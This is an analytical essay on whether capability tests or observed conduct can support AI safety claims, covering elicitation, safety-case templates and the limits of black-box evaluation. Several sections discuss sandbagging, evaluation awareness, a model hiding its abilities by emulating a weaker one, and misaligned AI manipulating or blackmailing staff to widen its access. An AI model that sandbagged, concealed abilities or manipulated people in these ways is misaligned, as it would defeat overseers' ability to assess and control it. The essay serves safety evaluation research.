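# Capability bounds and observed behaviour as evidence for AI safety claims

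## Ability, disposition and opportunity: what each kind of test can show

AI developers argue that a system is safe using evidence from tests before release and from watching it in use afterwards. Some of this evidence records what the system did, and some concerns the most it could do. The two kinds support different claims, and a developer, regulator or auditor who confuses them may trust a system for an invalid reason. The difference matters especially for AI agents, which combine a language model with tools (such as email, a web browser or a program that runs code) and carry out tasks over many steps.

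Suppose a company gives such an agent 200 office tasks, which include sorting invoices, answering customers, booking meetings and updating spreadsheets. An employee checks each result, and the agent never does anything harmful. It may lack the skill to do serious harm, such as getting a fraudulent payment past the accounts department. It may have the skill but be unwilling to use it that way. Or it may be both able and willing to do harm, but have had no opportunity in 200 ordinary tasks.

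All three explanations fit the record equally well, but they lead to different predictions if a thief replaces the honest employee and asks the agent to divert a payment. If the agent lacks the skill, the thief gets no useful help however he words the request. If only the agent's disposition stands in the way, the outcome depends on how well that disposition holds up under pressure, which the 200 ordinary requests did not test. If the record was clean because the agent had no occasion to misbehave, the thief's request now provides one.

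New instructions can have a similar effect without any thief. Suppose a manager tells the agent to bring overdue payments to zero by Friday, whatever it takes. If the agent was unable to forge an approval before, it still is, but its disposition may well change. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes moving a model along a scale from -3 to +3 using only system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. New tools cast doubt on all three explanations. Access to the company's bank account gives the agent opportunities it never had before, and an agent that could not do something by writing text may be able to do it once it can run code.

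Capability, or ability, is what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best at a task. Propensity, or disposition, is what a model tends to do in given circumstances. Reach is what a system's tools, permissions and surroundings allow it to affect. Observed conduct is the record of what a system did in tests or in use, such as the 200 checked tasks. Conduct depends on ability, disposition and reach together, so we can't infer any one of them directly from the record. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar division. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, developers must consider a model's capabilities, its propensities and its "affordances", such as access to tools.

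### Two kinds of evaluation

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed that developers test models for both ability and disposition. The group included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Dangerous-capability evaluations would test whether a model has the skills needed to cause extreme harm. The group listed nine, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (escaping to other computers and keeping itself running there). Alignment evaluations would measure whether a model has a propensity to use such skills to cause harm.

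Shevlane and colleagues connect the two with a rule of thumb. They would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. For the office agent, this means setting the 200 clean tasks aside at first and asking what the agent could do for a thief. If it could do a great deal, they want very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about the model's disposition before anyone deploys it.

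Assurance about a model's dispositions is likely to be harder to get than assurance about its abilities. If a model writes that it does not object to being shut down, that is little evidence of how it would behave with a real chance to prevent the shutdown. Tests of disposition have to cover a wide range of settings, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Ability and disposition also differ as quantities. In item response theory, a method that psychologists use to score tests, the chance that a test-taker of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b is

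P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and a sets how steep the curve is. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability never lowers it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argued that dispositions need a different curve. Take a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15), but a timid model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Success requires a disposition inside a band with a lower edge b₁ and an upper edge b₂, so they multiplied two logistic curves:

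P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the disposition, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. As the upper edge goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

To measure dispositions, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions easy enough that lack of ability would rarely explain a wrong answer. Across six families of models, ability and disposition together predicted results better than either did alone. The experiment doesn't estimate danger, because it tested harmless dispositions, such as a preference for red over blue, and measured success at a task. But any test of what a model tends to do has to rule out inability, as these questions were designed to do. A test of what a model can do also has to rule out reluctance, and the 200 office tasks rule out neither inability nor reluctance.

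### Why a success proves more than a failure

A successful test sets a lower limit on a system's ability. A capability bound is a claim about the upper limit, that a system's performance on some task does not exceed a stated level under stated conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set lower limits but not upper ones. In one benchmark it cites, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that hands a model its task, runs its tools and returns the results. The model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it had several, so the 5% result, though accurate for the original set-up, greatly underestimated its ability.

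A model can fail a test item for many reasons besides inability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, chance variation in the model's output and errors in the software that reads the answers, and treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. Testers therefore work hard at elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, added computation or further training to bring out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance on a test and the best it could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about ability describes only a testing configuration if it doesn't specify the elicitation used. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires developers who sign it to use state-of-the-art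 elicitation that matches both what potential misusers could manage and how the developer expects people to use the model.

Successes need scrutiny too. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that picks every word at random. Given enough runs, it would produce a correct answer to any question, but nobody would say it had the ability to answer. Memorisation is a more common problem than luck. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a public dataset of causes and effects, so a high score on it would reveal little about causal reasoning. Even a real success doesn't establish how reliable a system is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) counts a single completed run as evidence that a task is feasible, with little bearing on how often the system succeeds or how badly it might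 fail.

The standard for attributing a harmful ability to a system is lower, since even a single success may be unacceptable. This makes safety claims awkward to test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas safety research has to demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do. The number of failed attempts needed to support such a claim is partly a statistical question, but no number of them helps if the testers never found the set-up that works.

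### What it would mean for a model to try

One way to separate inability from unwillingness is to ask what would happen if the system tried. Philosophers have long analysed human ability this way, holding that a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. Harding and Sharadin adapt the idea to language models. On their conditional analysis, a model has an ability if there are some conditions (a prompt, a sampling method, a set of tools) in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. "Directed at the task" replaces "trying" and assumes nothing about the model's will or intentions.

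They also propose a test for whether an output counts as an attempt at a task: it must vary with changes that matter to the task and stay the same under changes that do not. For example, a model that answers 57 to 23 + 34 by adding will give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, but the same answer when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to reply "57" to everything would also reply "57" to 24 + 34, so its correct answer to the original question was not an attempt at addition. The tester discards outputs that were not attempts and measures how reliably the model succeeds on the rest.

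This count excludes refusals. A model that declines 200 requests for malicious software has made no attempts, so we can't tell from its record whether it could write the software. The office agent also never attempted a fraud, so it has no failed attempts that would suggest it can't commit one.

But "trying" is hard to define. In translation, almost any change to the wording matters to the task, so the tester can hardly make an irrelevant one. A more worrying case for safety is a model that can add but always answers one too high. Its answers change with the numbers and stay the same when only the phrasing changes, so the test counts it as trying to add, and the tester would record a lack of ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone cannot settle what an output is directed at, and that testers may need to examine the computation inside the model.

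Developers commonly train models on human ratings to make them refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task and leaves the ability in place, since a suitable prompt or a little more training brings the behaviour back. Suppose the training worked perfectly and no prompt could ever produce an attempt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would seem odd to say that it can do the task. As a possible solution, they suggest requiring that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model, which they measure by how probable the action is. This resolves the puzzle, but it makes ability depend partly on disposition, because the definition now includes what the model is likely to do.

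### The model and the system around it

A claim that an AI cannot do something must also specify whether it is about the trained network or the whole product. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model and treat everything around it as conditions of the test. A perfect content filter between the network and the user would mask the network's ability to produce hate speech. The network could still produce it, but the combined system could not. A claim of inability may then be true of the product customers use but false of the model inside it, and it stops being true of the product once the filter fails.

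Tools have the opposite effect. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts safety tests by what they let the agent use: text alone, a fixed set of tools, an open set that includes running code, or planning with a memory that persists between sessions. A model that is safe when limited to text may be unsafe when it has tools or persistent memory. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) concludes that a model with internet access needs different and probably stricter tests, and Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without their tools and filters.

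The company in the example tested one combination of model, permissions and supervising employee. If it upgrades the model or drops the supervision, its existing test record is for a different system.

### From test results to safety claims

Testers can't ask an agent to rob a real bank to see whether it can, so they use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the procedure in four steps. The developer picks a measure of risk, such as the number of hidden flaws a model might insert into company code each month, builds a proxy task, elicits the best performance it can on that task, and extrapolates from the result to a ceiling on the original measure. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that produces such a ceiling, but Barnett and Thiergart say no evaluation can do this.

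Developers compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which their own policy requires stronger safeguards. They can then use the comparison in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives examples of the claims involved. These examples include the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it (an inability argument), and the weaker claim that a system could cause such harm but restrictions prevent it.

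Sandbagging and evaluation awareness could each undermine any such argument. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, as with the model that always answers one too high. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which would allow it to behave differently in tests than in use. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), if a model can sandbag, every statement about its ability carries an error that nobody can measure.

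People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what evidence a safety claim should rest on. Some hold that it needs a capability bound, because inability is the only explanation for a system's safety that does not depend on its disposition or the user's intentions. Others, including Barnett and Thiergart, reply that current tests cannot establish such a bound. Others would rely partly on observed behaviour, particularly for systems already too capable for a claim of inability to be believable. Still others would constrain the system from outside, through permissions, physical safeguards and checks on its output, so that safety depends less on measuring ability.

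## The view that safety claims need a limit on ability

A capability bound is attractive mainly because it holds regardless of the system's aims, who uses the system or what situation arises, whereas a record of good conduct covers only the situations that someone sampled.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a good record can mislead. One is the black swan, a rare input that makes a system misbehave catastrophically. If one request in a million has this effect, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including one, but ten million requests from customers will include about ten. The other is distribution shift, where the conditions of use differ from those of the test. Millions of users, for instance, will together put more effort into getting around a model's refusals than any team of testers can. Both can change what a system attempts, but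 neither takes it beyond the abilities found in testing, provided the testers brought out its best performance.

A limit on ability also means the developer does not have to prove that the model has the aims the developer intended. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes this as an advantage of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims.

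### Four kinds of safety argument

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a reliable security service says it is safe (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the judgement of AI advisers that have already earned trust.

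Only the infant would pose no threat if the jail door were open and his character were bad. Clymer and colleagues therefore set a high standard for inability. The system must be unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power and after its developer has published it with every restriction removed. A control argument also claims that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, but only with its restrictions in place, so the argument fails if the restrictions fail.

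Clymer and colleagues break an inability argument into six claims:

- A red team (testers who play the attacker) has identified ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm.
- The red team has built proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training, on examples of people completing them.
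- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant ability.
- The system will stay incapable for as long as the developer deploys it.
- The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system are.

Only the claim that the system fails the tasks is a test result. The other claims are judgements about what that result means, and most disagreement about inability arguments is about these judgements.

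### The cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, worked out such an argument in detail for cyberattacks. They chose inability because they considered it the simplest and best understood reason why a system will not do something. They also noted that developers at the time relied on it heavily, often without saying so. Their template concerns a hypothetical system and reports no test results. It splits a broad claim into narrower ones until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support. Most splits also include a claim that nothing has been left out.

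The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split this into a claim about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and a claim about novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer argues that the system would not raise an attacker's skill to a higher level in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The developer cannot write tests for novel attacks because nobody has thought of them yet, so it promises to monitor for them, revise the safety case if they appear, and take the system offline in an emergency.

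This second half isn't an inability argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise it from the standpoint of safety engineering because the template attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, without explaining why the evidence supports that claim. This omission matters because monitoring detects an attack after it has begun. Monitoring can support a claim that the developer will respond quickly, but hardly a claim that there is no risk.

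For conventional attacks, the developer next writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The attacker uses the system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. The system fails the safety standard if it lets the attacker perform like a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

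The attack in the example requires finding a flaw and then exploiting it, and each step has its own set of proxy tasks. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to recover a hidden string of text from a prepared computer system. A program can grade them by checking whether the solver produced the string. To decide what score counts as dangerous, the developer ideally gives the same exercises to non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search to help them. Goemans and colleagues concede that volunteers in a study may not have the motives or practical constraints of real attackers.

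The template makes a separate claim of inability for each step, and it needs both. Failing at one step would be enough to stop the attack if the system had to carry it out alone, but a person who gets expert help finding flaws may be able to exploit them himself or pay someone who can.

The developer then measures the system's performance in several set-ups. The system may work alone, work with hints from a supervisor, or assist people so that the developer can measure how much it helps them. Several set-ups are needed because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent from the model and achieve more with it than by chatting with the model.

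Next, the developer has to show that the tests did not underestimate the system. Goemans and colleagues consider two reasons a score might be misleadingly low, either that the testers did not try hard enough or that the model was sandbagging. The effort required depends on the attacker in the risk model. Modest effort may be enough for a novice, but a nation state calls for the best known methods. Testers should keep revising prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning until they see no more accidental failures and further work brings little improvement.

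The lowest-level claim in the argument is a test result, for instance that the system scored below the apprentice's level on the flaw-finding exercises. If elicitation was adequate, the low score shows that the system can't do the exercises. If the exercises are also good proxies, the system can't raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level. If the same holds for every relevant risk model, conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk.

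Goemans and colleagues also list eight defeaters, specific doubts that would each break a step of the argument if true.

| Part of the argument | Defeater | Remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks | Harm happens faster than monitoring can catch it, especially if the model is openly published | None worked out |
| Novel attacks | The developer has strong incentives not to shut the model down | None worked out |
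| Risk models | Some methods of attack are secret for reasons of national security | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| Proxy tasks | Testers under commercial pressure choose tasks the model does badly | Outside checks on the choice of tasks |
| Proxy tasks | Combined scores miss what several skills can achieve together | Outside checks on tasks and thresholds |
| Elicitation | Other people improve the model in ways they don't publish | Cautious thresholds |
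| Elicitation | Attackers have better training data than the testers | Cautious thresholds |
| Elicitation | The model hides its ability even from fine-tuning | Watch for sudden jumps in ability between models |

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify these eight doubts. They rated seven as 62% to 73% likely and the eighth, the hiding of ability, as 19% likely. These figures deserve little weight because the panel of "experts" was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, playing assigned roles.

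Barrett and colleagues' arithmetic on the structure of the argument is more useful. One small part of the template, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, rests on seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the claim, a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. The claim concerns monitoring for new attacks rather than testing ability, but the same calculation applies to any conclusion that depends on all of its premises. They add that several different lines of support for the same claim might justify more confidence in it.

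### Testing the whole act or a required skill

To argue that an AI system is unable to carry out a harmful act, a developer can test the whole act or a skill that the act requires. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) calls these direct and indirect inability arguments. The paper applies them to an AI system that works inside the company that built it and tries to manipulate employees, for instance into giving it wider access to the company's computers.

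To make a direct argument, testers put the model in a realistic imitation of that workplace and see whether it can manipulate people. The tests need human participants and a model that will try to manipulate them, so the testers may use a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals. As an example of a passing result, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task.

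To make an indirect argument, testers look for a skill that the attack requires and the model lacks. Dassanayake and colleagues propose three skills that a manipulator would need: situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running), strategic planning, and theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want). A model that scores low enough on tests of these skills presumably could not carry out the full attack. Google DeepMind similarly argues that Gemini would need both great stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that it lacks enough of at least one.

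Dassanayake and colleagues consider indirect arguments weaker because these arguments assume that the list of skills covers every way of carrying out the attack. Strength in one skill may also make up for weakness in another. A model that reads people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation, so long-range planning may not be necessary. They recommend direct tests where possible, supplemented by indirect ones. But direct tests are hard to arrange. In July 2025, they knew of no test in which a model used manipulation to pursue an aim such as disabling oversight, whereas benchmarks for all three skills already existed.

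### A chain with one weak step

An inability argument has a simple logical core:

1. The harm requires step S.
2. The system cannot do S.
3. Therefore the system will not bring about the harm.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows regardless of what the system or its user wants. In practice, "cannot" usually means "rarely succeeds", so a numerical example helps.

Suppose that diverting a payment takes three steps. The office agent has to learn how the company approves payments, write a convincing false invoice, and get past a check by the bank. Testers elicit the best performance they can on each step and find success rates of 90%, 60% and 4%. Every attempt in which the whole fraud succeeds is also an attempt in which the agent gets past the bank, so the fraud can't succeed more often than that step does:

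P(fraud) ≤ min(0.90, 0.60, 0.04) = 0.04.

This limit doesn't assume that the steps are independent. If they were, the testers could multiply the three rates and get 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.0216, or about 2%. But the steps may well succeed together. A company that is careless about invoices may also use a bank that is careless about checks, and the few cases in which the agent gets past the bank may be the same ones in which the other steps succeed. The fraud would then succeed 4% of the time, so the tests wouldn't justify a developer's claim of 2%.

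The 4% chance of success is for a single attempt. If a thief can make 25 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64%. Whether 4% is low enough depends on how many attempts a thief can make. The testers should also give the agent a good invoice before testing it against the bank's check. Otherwise some of its failures will be due to bad invoices, and a thief who writes his own will succeed more often than the agent did in the test.

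Now suppose the agent has another way around the third step. It can write to a manager and persuade him to waive the bank's check, which works 70% of the time. At least one of the two routes is then open in at most 4% + 70% = 74% of cases, and the limit becomes

P(fraud) ≤ min(0.90, 0.60, 0.74) = 0.60.

The agent is no better at getting past the bank than before, and the test of that step was accurate. But the limit has risen from 4% to 60%, because the step was never necessary. The same thing happens if the thief phones the manager himself. Testing the model cannot confirm that a harm requires a certain step, because that is a claim about the world.

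### Missing routes, better models and easy harms

An argument that a model is unable to cause a harm depends on a complete list of routes to that harm. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", so they ask only that the team be competitive with the people and systems it imitates. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind. They assume, without evidence, that their template covers every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every major reason a test might underestimate a model's abilities.

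The need for completeness also weakens the contrast between a limit on ability and a record of good conduct. A list of routes is also a sample, because it includes only the routes somebody thought of. It is a better sample than 200 ordinary office tasks because the people who compiled it were looking for the worst, but how much better depends on who they were. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who want to release a model may unintentionally choose tests that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability, and they recommend giving reviewers the explicit job of finding flaws. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of inadvertent launch.

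Even a complete list covers only one version of the system at one time. Clymer and colleagues note that a model may learn while in use, and that better scaffolding may appear after the tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* contrasts this with aircraft software, which stays fixed after certification. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know when the model has changed. A developer can allow for some improvement by keeping a safety margin between the measured ability and the level considered dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this margin with easier versions of the dangerous task, since a system that fails even those is further from the dangerous level. However, a developer that has published the model for anyone to download can't withdraw it once the margin is gone.

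For the most capable systems, there may be no margin between what they can do and what would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments strong on practicality and on the confidence they can give, but weak on how well they extend to more powerful systems. They expect that a system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money to keep copies of itself running on the internet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, reworks Google DeepMind's case to rely mainly on control measures. It finds many defeaters that would be fatal to an inability argument on its own, and a strong case for removing the inability branch altogether.

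Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even to a weak model. Engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to decisions made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm, not merely to tests in which it didn't crash. Testing is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues say that an argument based on tests of a finished model would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. A defender could reply that inability arguments at least rely on tests of the worst the system can do, and not just of whether it behaves well. That answers part of the objection, but the argument still lacks reasons from the model's design and training.

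Finally, a limit on ability offers no protection against harms that take little skill. The cyber template concerns whether a system raises an attacker to a higher level of skill. A system that only let him send ten thousand crude fraudulent emails instead of ten might pass, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that future work needs to cover the scale and frequency of attacks. Dassanayake and colleagues similarly point out that some manipulation is quite simple, since an AI system that comes across compromising information about an employee already has the means to blackmail him. The office agent could do serious damage by deleting the company's customer records, which takes no more skill than updating a spreadsheet. The company can't show that the agent is unable to do this, because it bought the agent to do that kind of work.

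## The view that tests can never set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue that no current testing method can show that a model lacks an ability, however difficult the ability is. An inability argument doesn't apply to harms that are easy to cause, and they doubt that it holds for hard ones either.

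### Why a failure leaves the limit open

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a successful test shows the minimum a developer must protect against, but not how much further the protection should go, because testers have no principled way to check whether they have brought out a model's best performance. When GPT-4 Turbo first failed on most of the buffer overflows, that result gave no indication of how much better it would do with new scaffolding.

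A model can also gain a skill after the tests end, without any further training. Language models can pick up new tasks from instructions and examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose the office agent can write a false invoice but doesn't know how the bank checks payments. A thief may be able to supply that knowledge by pasting the bank's manual into the conversation. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may look safe because it narrowly fails the test for every component skill, yet still be able to reach the required level through in-context learning. This threatens any safety argument that relies on the model being weak at one step, since the model may improve at that step once someone explains it.

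Clymer and colleagues' version of the inability argument relies on fine-tuning to bring out any ability the model has. Barnett and Thiergart think this may work where people can write the training examples, as they can for known software flaws. Fine-tuning doesn't work for a model that could discover new kinds of flaw, because nobody can write examples of those.

Developers also hope to detect danger in advance by testing for precursor abilities, which are easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the precursor might not come first. Even if it does, the dangerous ability may appear before the next scheduled test, and a better elicitation method could raise both at once.

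Barnett and Thiergart's argument is weaker for misuse than for AI systems that act on their own. To assess misuse, testers need to find only what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it can do. This may be possible if the testers have a helpful-only model and can fine-tune it while the attacker can't. They lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, because attackers can then retrain it too. It is also hard to know whether testers can match a hostile state, whose skills are secret. Barnett and Thiergart therefore consider misuse testable in principle, but think it extremely likely that current tests miss important threats. For a system pursuing its own aims, testers would have to match the system itself rather than a human attacker, and it may be better at using its abilities than they are at eliciting them.

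Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests might set one kind of upper limit. The company might one day be able to show that no novice thief could get a forged approval out of its agent, but on their view it could not show that the agent is unable to forge one.

### Two imaginary models

Even perfect effort by the testers would not remove the problem, as two thought experiments show. Suppose a system correctly answers all 500 questions in a test of cyberattack skills. Unknown to the testers, it is a look-up table that contains only those questions and their answers. It has no answer to a 501st question, so its perfect score does not show an ability that extends beyond the test.

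Suppose another system gets all 500 wrong. It has one component that can plan attacks and one that can't, and it sends every test question to the one that can't. It answers all other questions with its full ability. The testers see only failures, but the system is dangerous in use.

Neither system is realistic, but anyone confident that real models are different must be relying on more than the 500 answers, such as knowledge of how developers train models or a theory of how models generalise. These may be good reasons, and a safety case should state them as premises. Otherwise, two people with different theories can draw opposite conclusions from the same test result.

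The look-up table is much easier to catch because any new question exposes it, while a new question exposes the other system only if that system doesn't recognise it as part of a test. This is another reason to trust a success more than a failure.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, proved a related result for very simple programs. Each program reads a string of n bits and outputs 0 if it handles that input correctly and 1 if it fails. One program never fails. Another fails on W consecutive inputs, starting at a random place. If a tester tries T inputs, the chance that any of them falls in the bad stretch is at most

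T × W / 2ⁿ.

A 40-bit input has about 1.1 trillion possible values. If a program fails on a stretch of 2,001 of them, a tester who tries 100 million has at most an 18% chance of finding a failure. Otherwise, the tester sees the same results as for a program that never fails. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help. Neither does knowing that the program is small, because checking whether a number lies in a certain range takes very little code. If "failure" means giving dangerous help, the tester can't certify that the program never gives it.

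Such gaps can arise without concealment. Srivastava's preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. In black-box tests, testers observe only a system's inputs and outputs. Srivastava argues that if they can expect to see hardly any of the inputs that matter, no calculation based on the test results can reliably estimate the risk in use.

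### Agents as sets of distinctions

When a test misses an ability, the usual explanation is that the testers did not push the model hard enough. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, looks instead at the evaluator, the person or AI model that marks the replies. An evaluator can't reward or penalise a difference it can't detect.

Mahran treats an agent, whether evaluator or model, as two steps. Perception P turns an input s into an internal state, and emission E turns that state into a reply, so the agent's behaviour is

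β(s) = E(P(s)).

If two inputs produce the same internal state, the agent cannot tell them apart. Grouping such inputs together partitions the set of all inputs, meaning it divides the set into non-overlapping cells. The theory assumes that a reply depends on the input only through the internal state, so an agent gives the same reply to every input in a cell.

Mahran's own worked example has twenty inputs, but four are enough. Each is a written solution to a sum:

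- a has sound reasoning and the answer 3.
- b has flawed reasoning and the answer 3.
- c has flawed reasoning and the answer 8.
- d has sound reasoning and the answer 8.

The evaluator reads only the final answer, so its partition is {a,b} and {c,d}. It gives three models what Mahran calls an echo test, in which it sends an input and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that input. If it sends b, it accepts either a or b.

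| Input sent | Reply of a model that separates all four but hides it | Reply of a model that reads only answers | Reply of a model that confuses b with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a | a |
| b | a | a | b |
| c | d | d | b (fails) |
| d | d | d | d |

The model that separates all four passes can give exactly the same replies as the model that reads only answers. Mahran calls this emulation from above. It is possible because each of the first model's cells lies inside one of the evaluator's cells, so the first model can compute from its internal state which cell the evaluator would put the input in, and then give a standard reply for that cell. Its reply is ρ(h(P(s))), where h converts the model's internal state into the evaluator's and ρ picks one reply for each of the evaluator's cells.

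The model that confuses b with c must give both inputs the same reply. No single reply can have both 3 and 8 as its answer, so the model fails on one of them, which in the table is c. Mahran calls this detection from below. The failure reveals only this confusion. The evaluator cannot distinguish a from b and never finds out that the model can.

Suppose an evaluator divides four inputs into two groups, {a,b} and {c,d}. There are 15 ways to partition four inputs, and a model that passes on all four must keep the two groups apart, which rules out 11 of them. The remaining four range from the evaluator's own partition to the one that separates all four inputs. The pass therefore sets a lower limit on the distinctions the model draws, but no upper limit.

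Mahran proves that no other test this evaluator can grade would show more about which distinctions a model draws. Harder questions and better scaffolding affect the model but don't change the evaluator's partition. A better evaluator does help. If a colleague who reads only the reasoning joins the first evaluator, the colleague separates {a,d} from {b,c}, so together they separate all four inputs. A cooperative model can then prove that it follows the reasoning by passing. But if the concealing model keeps giving the replies in the table, it fails on b and c, just as the model that reads only answers does, so the two evaluators still can't tell concealment from weakness.

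Treating failure as a sign of concealment would therefore be a mistake. The original evaluator would accuse the model that honestly confuses b with c and clear the one that is hiding something. Asking the model doesn't help either. A test can refute a model's false claim that it separates two inputs, but a model that falsely claims to confuse them can behave as if it does.

If a model can copy a weaker model exactly, no evaluator can tell the two apart by their behaviour. Mahran concludes that any safety case that infers inability from behaviour alone must assume that the model cooperates, meaning that it passes tests whenever it can. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly argues that Google DeepMind assumed the inability it set out to show, since a model with even modest strategic awareness would have had the means and incentive to fail the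 tests.

### Where the theory may not fit real models

Mahran's theory is about discrimination (telling inputs apart), not competence at a task. Discrimination is necessary for competence but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a program that only copies its input would pass every echo test but could do nothing else. Mahran counts copying as perception, so a language model that can repeat its prompt can tell any two prompts apart. Detection from below therefore rarely applies to such a model, and its wrong answers are failures of competence, which the theory doesn't describe.

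This is a serious limitation, because inability arguments are mostly about competence. The office agent can easily tell an invoice from a bank's security check, but the company wants to know whether it can get past the check. Emulation from above still matters, since a model that can do a task can usually also give the answers of one that can't, but this was fairly obvious without the theory. Mahran adds an account of when an evaluator could notice the difference.

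The theory also excludes memory between test inputs, so it does not cover an agent that keeps notes from earlier sessions. Random variation in replies also weakens detection from below. A model that confuses two inputs has at most a one-in-four chance of passing on both by luck. If the evaluator sends each input five times, the chance of passing every time falls to at most 1 in 1,024. Detection is certain only if the evaluator sends both confused inputs, which it may never do in practice.

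The theory assumes that the model can compute the imitation it needs for concealment. In the four-input example, this takes a small table. To imitate a weaker language model across thousands of questions, a model would have to predict which questions the weaker model gets wrong and what mistakes it makes. Mahran proves that a suitable rule for replying exists, but does not prove that a real model could find it or would use it.

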